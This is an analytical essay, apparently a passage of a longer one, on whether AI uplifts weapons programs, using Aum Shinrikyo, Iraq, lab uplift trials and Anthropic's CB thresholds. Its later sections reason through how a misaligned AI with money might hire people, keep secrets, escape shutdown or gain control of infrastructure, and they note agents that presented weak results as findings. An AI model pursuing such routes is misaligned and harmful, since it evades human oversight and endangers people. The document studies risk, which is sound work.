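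Bergen nonetheless fears that the next decades will be worse, because artificial intelligence and synthetic biology may lower the barriers that stopped earlier groups. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise argues that groups like Aum could do far more damage with AI assistance. That follows if the cult mainly lacked knowledge. The record partly supports this for the biological program, whose staff lacked practice. But the cult's members also ignored their own test results, lied to their leader and twice reorganized their plans around the police, and it is less clear that better instructions would have fixed any of those problems.

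Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, estimate the expected harm from terrorism as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage if it does. They expect AI to raise the first two more clearly than the third, because practical barriers to carrying out an attack remain. Their analysis does not rely on Aum, but it is useful for describing the cult, which made many attempts, had little chance of success with biological weapons, and did far less damage with chemical weapons than it wanted. They also think that people can gain practical skills in war zones that they cannot get from text alone, which matches Danzig's account of why the cult's biologists did so badly.

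## Whether AI systems now supply the missing skill and management

Aum's biologists could read about techniques they had never practiced, but reading did not make them competent. An AI system offers more help than a textbook because it can answer follow-up questions and look at photographs of a failed experiment. If that help can replace practice or good management, almost anyone could now cheaply buy what earlier programs lacked.

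AI models had begun to beat experts on written tests by 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. These tests did not involve handling living cells.

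### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the advantage carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that screen dangerous requests.

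For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organizers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies so that money and materials would not limit them, but skill and time still limited nearly everyone.

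The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, the difference means little, and two more in the AI group would have reversed the order.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, and that difference was significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. The study tracked 22 smaller steps across the work, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group reached that step.

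Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

| Comparison | Success rate with AI ÷ success rate without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Three core tasks, estimated from the pooled data | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
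| One typical task, estimated from the pooled data | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The matching upper limits in the top and bottom rows are a coincidence.

If a novice with the internet succeeds at some task 20 percent of the time, the central estimate implies a 28 percent success rate with AI, and the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 implies a range from 15 to 52 percent. AI could therefore slightly lower the success rate, leave it unchanged or more than double it. Under the statistical model, the probability that AI helps is about 86 percent.

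The uncertainty grows with the number of steps in a project. In the earlier illustration, a group with a one in five chance at each of four steps succeeded about once in 625 attempts. If AI multiplies the chance at every step by 1.42, the group succeeds once in about 150 attempts. At the top of the interval it succeeds once in 13, and at the bottom once in about 2,100. This arithmetic assumes that AI helps equally at every step and that the steps are independent. There was no sign of compounding in the trial, where the estimate for the three core tasks together was no higher than the estimate for one. Still, the interval is much too wide to settle the odds of a long project, even if it looks tolerable for a single task.

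The trial was also too small for its purpose. Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning it that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, though it is better evidence against a very large effect.

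Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to finish. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought an outbreak caused by people would be only twice as likely if a future trial showed AI raising success fivefold. They seem to think that laboratory skill is one obstacle among several. They had overestimated the AI group's success by a factor of about five, which is a reason for caution about their other numbers.

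### Wrong advice or missing skill

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People with AI found it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped them. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may convey some laboratory skills better than text does. The Glasgow physicists in Collins's study also learned some skills better by watching than by reading.

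But a lack of practice explains only part of the low success rate. Researchers at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), looks closely at one core task, which began with choices that people could make entirely on a computer.

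The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 people in the AI group originally counted as choosing correctly had worked from a plan that could succeed. Twelve of those 29 finished the task, a success rate of 41 percent. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. The original count gave a success rate of 21 percent, which suggested that most of the 56 had failed at the lab work.

The 41 percent is probably slightly too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis also covers only one task. Even so, some of what had looked like missing tacit knowledge was explicit knowledge that the models had got wrong, an error that better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a trial with newer models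 could find a larger effect.

As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial. A co-author of the original trial, writing for METR, would like to see a new one every six months. The original cost $1.9 million, about as much as a large set of written test questions, and took four people more than a year. He says the main barrier to running more trials is finding excellent staff, and that cost matters less.

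Written tests of newer models give a partial answer. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), models were better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at tasks that called for tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would think best. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) tested models on interpreting raw data in 100 routine laboratory tasks, and reports improvement between two recent models as well as remaining weaknesses. The 2025 trial found that good answers on tests did not reliably lead to good work by a beginner, and tests of the model alone, like these, cannot show whether that gap has closed.

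### How much of a barrier tacit knowledge is

Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former weapons scientists are the main support for the view that practical skill remains a serious barrier. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes Vector, a Soviet laboratory founded in the 1970s. It recruited leading virologists from the local university, and experienced weapons scientists from another site trained them. The new staff still needed about five years to learn the work. American scientists, who started without such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades.

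She adds that skill with one organism helps little with another, so a group that switches after a failure loses most of what it has learned. Aum switched after a failure, and then switched back. Skill may not even transfer from one laboratory to another. A researcher from Belgium spent a year mastering one technique in a New York laboratory but could not repeat it when he went home.

When she asked former Soviet and American weapons scientists whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, they first said it would be easy. They changed their minds after she had them describe each stage in turn. Experts in any field can make this mistake, because a practiced person forgets how much a beginner does not know. The same caution may apply to AI advice, which can be correct and still leave out things that no written source mentions.

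Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger of current models, partly because the assessments rest on the mistaken assumption that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. In a version RAND published later that year, they warn that such assessments may create a false sense of security. They base part of their case on a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive.

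This example shows that a determined individual can sometimes do difficult practical work without an organization behind him. It is less persuasive about biology, because Danzig thought people could get furthest by following a recipe in chemistry. Brent and McKelvey's more general complaint is harder to dismiss. An assessor who assumes that the skill comes only from years of practice will never judge a model's advice dangerous, however good it is.

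The two sides are partly using "tacit knowledge" to mean different skills. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a long procedure reliably and recognize common faults takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Jia and colleagues think the literature on tacit knowledge is mostly about this last skill, and that some ways of causing harm need only the basic ones.

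Hong's trial supports the first half of that argument. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks. The organizers had expected far fewer, because people supposedly learn this skill from a mentor. Almost everyone failed at the rest of the core work, with or without AI. The second half, about how little skill some harm requires, is an assertion that the trial could not test. Historical failures do not settle it either, since most of those programs were trying to build a weapon that an army would accept or that would kill on a large scale.

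Evidence from physical laboratories suggests that AI helps beginners to start and to get further, mainly by supplying explicit knowledge, and that how much further depends on how good the advice is. It does not support the stronger claim by the Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, that language models can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience".

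### Help for people who already have experts

Iraq, South Africa and the Soviet Union employed trained scientists, so we can learn little from a trial with beginners about how much AI would have helped them. METR expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run, because such teams are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. For now, the main public evidence comes from the companies that make the models.

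With each major release of its Claude models, Anthropic publishes a system card that describes its safety tests. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 is about new weapons.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It reached the same judgments for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, it found, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, because the model could not functionally replace rare expert talent, which the company calls the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

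A "well-resourced" team has laboratories, materials and scientists as well as money, and AI advice might add to these or replace some of them. If it adds to them, each scientist gets more done, and a government with several hundred specialists, like Iraq's, gains much more than a group with none. If it replaces them, a rich group that cannot hire specialists, like Aum, could for the first time use its money to obtain their skills. Taken together, Anthropic's June and September judgments mean that its models already add to what an expert team can do but do not yet replace its best members.

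That reading depends on the wording of Anthropic's threshold, which has changed. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 system card, a model used to reach CB-2 if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons capable of far more damage than past catastrophes. The newer version requires a model to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

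This difference affects how to read the June finding. A model that gives significant help to well-resourced attackers nearly fits the older description, which also required a weapon of extreme destructiveness. Under the newer description, such a model stays below the threshold as long as the team still needs its specialists. A reader who sees only "CB-2 not crossed" could easily conclude that the model is of little use to a state program, but Anthropic does not say that.

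These are also a company's judgments of its own products, and crossing a threshold would presumably oblige it to do more. In an outside review of the September decision, MCNAIR likewise interprets CB-2 as a question of whether a well-resourced team could use the model to replace extremely specialized expertise, and notes how heavily the assessment relies on labor-intensive evaluations. Anthropic publishes its doubts along with its conclusions, which makes the judgments more credible, but outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests.

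### Research judgment and management

Good advice would not have been enough for Iraq, whose scientists missed their own deadlines and hid the delays. No published experiment tests whether AI can manage a weapons program, and none should. The nearest evidence comes from research on AI done by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on one of Anthropic's models. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, extra credits for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, graded the results as they would a submission to a major conference.

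The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested sensible ideas on small, unsuitable datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 spent and hours left, although the agents could see their remaining budget and their papers fell short of the agents' own standard. As with the historical programs, the unspent money suggests that the binding constraint was something else, in this case the agents' judgment about how to use their resources.

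The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Saddam's officials hid bad news from the person who could act on it, while these agents received the bad news themselves and carried on, much as Aum kept using material that had failed its own tests.

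Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already settled on their own way of answering the question. Repeating one test with a different company's model reproduced nearly all the failures, so they are probably not specific to one product. The result may date quickly, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models. Agents do better when progress is easy to score. In one project that Kirgis and colleagues list, many agents working in parallel improved a method of training AI models and reportedly beat a human comparison.

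AI agents that need a clear measure of progress may be of limited use to a weapons program. Bad management seems to have hurt Iraq most in its nuclear work, where progress was hard to measure, so such agents would have helped least there.

An AI adviser might still have helped in a narrower way, by giving a ruler some of the independent checking that Kampani thinks secret programs lack. But it could only have checked the records it was given, and in Iraq frightened officials wrote those records.

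## What the record implies for an AI that has money and little else

Every program described so far had a human sponsor, with AI as at most an adviser. Some people also worry about an AI system that is its own sponsor. Imagine a system that pursues aims its developers never intended and controls a large sum of money, but has no staff, laboratory or materials. The history of weapons programs offers some reassurance about such a system:

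1. Weapons programs with ample money have failed for want of skill, materials, organization or time.
2. Their money converted poorly into the things they lacked.
3. An AI holding money would lack those things too.
4. So its wealth says little about its power to build such weapons.

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, but several writers have made large parts of it. The closest is *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay answering Holden Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky and another writer on AI risk. It objects that new technology needs factories, particular materials, repeated testing and know-how gained by doing the work, and that intelligence alone cannot produce these quickly. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years from first design to large-scale production.

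Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he lists four things an AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and stay hidden for long enough, and the ability to carry on without people. Money is not on the list. His team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed, though he thinks someone could plausibly build one that has them, perhaps by accident. Causing extinction is much harder than building a weapon, so an AI with a smaller aim might need less.

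Writers on the other side don't rest their case on money either. Karnofsky's summary of the standard argument for an AI takeover, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, lists generating vast wealth alongside hacking, manipulating people and planning better than humans can. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI would have the other abilities, and how useful they would be without a physical base.

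### What the failures prove

Some rich weapons programs have failed, but others have succeeded. The Manhattan Project's money made an enormous difference because the United States already had the engineers and firms to use it. The record therefore supports the claim that money is not enough. The stronger claim, that wealth is a poor predictor of success, holds only while something other than money is the binding constraint.

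There are also few cases, especially outside government. Aum and the Islamic State are the best-known rich groups that tried to build weapons of mass destruction. If each had had a 50% chance of success, there would still have been a 25% chance that both failed. The problems inside the programs are therefore better evidence of how hard these weapons are to build than the number of failures.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* suggests that motive may be the scarce input. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in the piece that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them. If she is right, we can infer little about how hard attacks are from how rare they are. A hostile AI would,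 by assumption, have the motive. But this objection doesn't apply to Iraq or Aum, which badly wanted their weapons and still failed.

### Why money converted so poorly

Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown journal, offers the best support for the claim about conversion. It is about people who use AI, but most of its points apply to any buyer of skill. Ouagrham-Gormley says that some tacit knowledge belongs to a team as a whole and tends to disappear when the team splits up, and that some is part of an organization's habits. Hiring individuals therefore gives a sponsor neither kind of knowledge.

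One of her examples is a Soviet biological weapon designed in Russia and sent to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. The transfer was within one country and had the government's full support, and the plant received full protocols and samples, but it took five years to make the weapon. Scientists from the original institute had to come and work beside the staff, and adapting the process to local conditions still took three years of experiments. The result differed from the original.

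She also argues that export controls create technical problems as well as raising prices. A covert program has to buy from many sources, and the pieces may not fit together, so it must do extra research, which exposes further gaps in its skill. Libya's position was closer to this than to that of a buyer who pays more for the same goods.

Still, how much money helps a weapons program depends on who is spending it. Fear of discovery kept Aum, and for years Iraq, from hiring the specialists they needed. An AI might be a less erratic buyer than either, but it would have fewer lawful ways to buy.

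What money can buy may also change. University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats* suggests that AI could lower the barriers posed by tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardized. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* says that robotics and automated laboratories could reduce the competence an attacker needs, but that practitioners consider the danger less imminent than public debate suggests. By contrast, George Mason University's summary of Ouagrham-Gormley's work says that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve. Both have happened before. The machine that copies DNA removed the need for a technician with exceptional manual skill, but someone still had to know what to do with the copies.

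### When the AI is the expert

The weakest part of the reassuring argument is the claim that an AI would lack skill and management just as Iraq and Aum did. An advanced AI might already have the expertise for which Aum had to recruit a chemist. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a company running a model on many machines already has a small civilization's worth of minds, and that growth which takes human populations centuries can take an AI minutes. It adds that AI systems could rely on human infrastructure until they had something better.

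An AI could solve some of the problems that Ouagrham-Gormley describes by copying itself. The copies would start with the same skills, so they would not need years to learn each other's habits, and they could all use what any one of them wrote down. But they would also share the same errors. Extra attempts help only if they fail independently, as with the parallel routes to a bomb, so adding copies would help little if they all held the same mistaken belief.

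Copying also cannot supply measurements that nobody has made. A reply posted under *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* argues, however, that intelligence can substitute for experiment, so a mind far beyond the best human scientists might need only a tiny fraction of the usual trials. It adds that an AI could choose among many possible technologies and needs only one in which thinking can replace most of the testing. The writer expects the step from roughly human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots to take between a day and five years.

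That range is so wide that it mostly reflects ignorance. The argument is plausible for wasted experiments, of which Iraq and Aum ran many, but weaker for facts that nobody could have worked out in advance. In 1942, excellent physicists could not tell which route to fissile material would be cheapest, and they found out by building the plants.

Existing AI systems are much less capable than those imagined in the reply, judging by the 2025 laboratory trial and Anthropic's assessments. Any reassurance based on these results would no longer hold if the results changed.

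### The toy program again

The imaginary program in the first section shows what happens when skill becomes easy to get. Each unit needs 20 million dollars, three teams and a workshop year, so with six teams and eight workshop years the program makes two units whether it has 100 million dollars or 400 million.

If AI advice lets each team do twice as much, a unit needs only one and a half teams. Output rises to four units, and a larger budget still adds nothing. If AI replaces the teams completely, the smaller budget buys five units and the larger one buys eight, the most that workshop time allows. The original example left out controlled materials, which no AI can produce by thinking. If each unit requires such a material and the program can get only enough for one, it makes one unit.

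| Condition | Budget of $100 million | Budget of $400 million | What binds at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 units | 2 units | Teams |
| AI doubles what each team can do | 4 | 4 | Teams |
| AI replaces the teams | 5 | 8 | Workshop time |
| AI replaces the teams, but there is material for only one unit | 1 | 1 | Material |
| AI replaces the teams, but there is no workshop | 0 | 0 | Premises |

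Extra money matters only in the third of the five rows, where AI has removed the shortage of skill and no physical constraint has replaced it. The reassuring argument fails in that case. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the budget was irrelevant, and would be badly wrong about the third.

The row that applies may depend on the weapon. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI will reduce costs most for weapons whose main expense is expertise, such as biological weapons. Nuclear weapons would still require expensive enrichment and large-scale manufacturing, even if technical advice were free. If this is right, the historical record is reassuring about nuclear weapons but much less so about biological ones.

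The essay is too confident when it goes further and claims that Aum's weapons would have been many orders of magnitude more lethal with better technical help. In the earlier illustration of four steps with a one in five chance at each, an AI that made two steps certain would improve the odds of success from one in 625 to one in 25, and one that made three certain would improve them to one in five. The gain depends on how many steps mainly require knowing what to do, and much of Aum's trouble had other causes.

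The reassurance about nuclear weapons also has a weakness. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) argues that AI may lower tacit-knowledge barriers in nuclear work, that it can be combined with other new tools, and that its effects extend from warhead design to the fuel cycle. If that is right, and Kemp is right that the main remaining difficulty in enrichment is managing the research, AI help with engineering and management could bring a badly run state closer to fissile material. It would do less for an actor with no territory to build on.

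### An AI, a state and a cult

The other inputs are harder for software to replace. The table compares the historical programs with an AI that has only money.

| Input | A state (Iraq, South Africa) | A cult (Aum Shinrikyo) | An AI with only money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Hundreds or thousands, under national law | Devoted members, few with the right training | Copies of itself for desk work, hired strangers for physical work |
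| Premises | Its own territory and factories | Land and buildings it owned | Only what people hold for it |
| Legal standing | Makes the law | A recognized religion that police handled cautiously | None of its own |
| Controlled goods | Some lawful trade, secret purchasing, local production | Ordinary purchases, limited by fear of being traced | Only through people, who face the same controls |
| Secrecy | Secret police and closed borders, against satellites and inspectors | A small inner circle | Few insiders to talk, but electronic records of much that it does |
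| Patience | Up to three decades | About five years, with interruptions | No natural limit, if it keeps running |

AI systems cannot currently own property or sign contracts in their own name, so the money an AI "has" legally belongs to a person or a company. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* notes that governments can freeze such funds, and that an AI with its own territory would face blockades and sanctions instead. Freezing the accounts of a program like Iraq's would have left it with its scientists, buildings and uranium. The same measure would take nearly everything from an AI that has little besides money, provided the authorities knew which accounts to freeze.

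Software does not age, so patience could be an AI's great advantage over a group like Aum, which ran out of time, but only if the AI keeps running with the same aims. AI companies often replace their models and can shut them down. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the mere threat of an inspection or police action has led programs in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Japan to halt work, move equipment or destroy stocks. Each halt delays the work and may also ruin working material that is sensitive to handling. An AI that feared discovery would also have to choose between pausing and risking exposure, without the protection a government gives its own laboratories.

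### Hiring people

An AI without a body needs people for physical work, and past sponsors found such people hard to manage even when they could meet them. According to the critique, leaders like Napoleon won loyalty through personal presence and accomplishments, which would be difficult for an AI communicating by text or video. The AI could use a human front man, but it would then depend on him to keep everyone else loyal. It could also use bribes and threats, but successful leaders have mainly won obedience in other ways.

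The reply under the essay points out that many people in history held power behind the throne, ruling through others with official titles. It also cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient, as a sign that an AI could attract followers of its own. The first example also supports the critique, since, as the reply admits, such rulers lose their power when the people with titles stop listening. The second is harder to dismiss, because many people now talk to AI systems every day and some grow attached to them. It is unclear whether that attachment would survive an order to do something dangerous and illegal.

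A weapons program also needs more than loyalty from its staff. Hymans expects people who work for pay or out of fear to make false promises and hide faults. An AI would be badly placed to catch this, because it would know the state of the laboratory mainly through what its workers sent it. Saddam had a similar problem, even though he could have visited in person. Cameras and instruments may reduce the disadvantage, but the AI would have to trust whoever installed them.

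A project is harder to keep secret the more people know about it and the longer it runs. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 percent chance each year of revealing it, through conscience, carelessness or a quarrel over money. Five people would have about a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret for one year. Twenty people would have about a 13 percent chance of keeping it for five years, and 300 people would almost certainly fail within a year. South Africa kept a bomb factory of about that size secret for years, so a state with security laws and a staff who share its cause can push the risk per person far below 2 percent, but a sponsor who hires strangers has neither advantage.

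Aum and the Soviet Union tried to protect secrecy by telling people as little as possible, but people who do not know the purpose of a task cannot easily notice when it is going wrong. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks most covert programs have this problem, because the need to avoid detection shapes their organization in ways that hinder learning. An AI could take over some of the coordination that staff were not allowed to do among themselves, and this may be its most useful contribution. But it would have to rely on reports from people who did not understand what they were reporting on to notice problems.

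### Where the analogy stops

This record concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but an AI could become dangerous without building any. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* examines an argument in which AI could take control of the future from humans either through rapid destruction or by gradually gaining power and resources. The history of weapons programs provides some evidence about the first route but very little about the second, where wealth is part of what the AI gains.

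*Takeover Not Required*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, claims that superintelligent systems would probably gain control of important parts of the economy and infrastructure gradually, without any hostile action. They could later use those resources for their own ends, or to build supply chains beyond human supervision. Like the United States in 1942, a system in that position would have staff, premises and industrial firms as well as money, and the American record shows that money works very well under those conditions.

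This claim about the future depends on people continuing to hand over control. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reasonably treats power over the physical world as a separate step in Yudkowsky's argument that needs its own support. The failures of Iraq and Aum cannot support or refute that step, because nobody was offering either of them control of infrastructure such as the power grid.

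Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could carry out an extinction plan while people might still resist. The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that humans might lose control first, after which an AI would have as much time as it liked. Iraq and Aum ran out of time because other people could interrupt them. If nobody can interrupt an AI, the argument from time no longer applies, but the argument that an AI would struggle to reach that position still does.

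Some weapons already exist, and the history of building them is no evidence of who might gain control of a finished one. Vermeer lists control over such physical systems as a separate requirement.

Finally, an AI could act through a government that already has laboratories, territory and trained people. The state would pay, and the AI, as its adviser, would need no premises or legal standing. The state's own limits would then apply. A well-run state might save time with such an adviser, but a badly run one would still have to supply it with accurate reports. In either case the AI would need influence over the government more than wealth.
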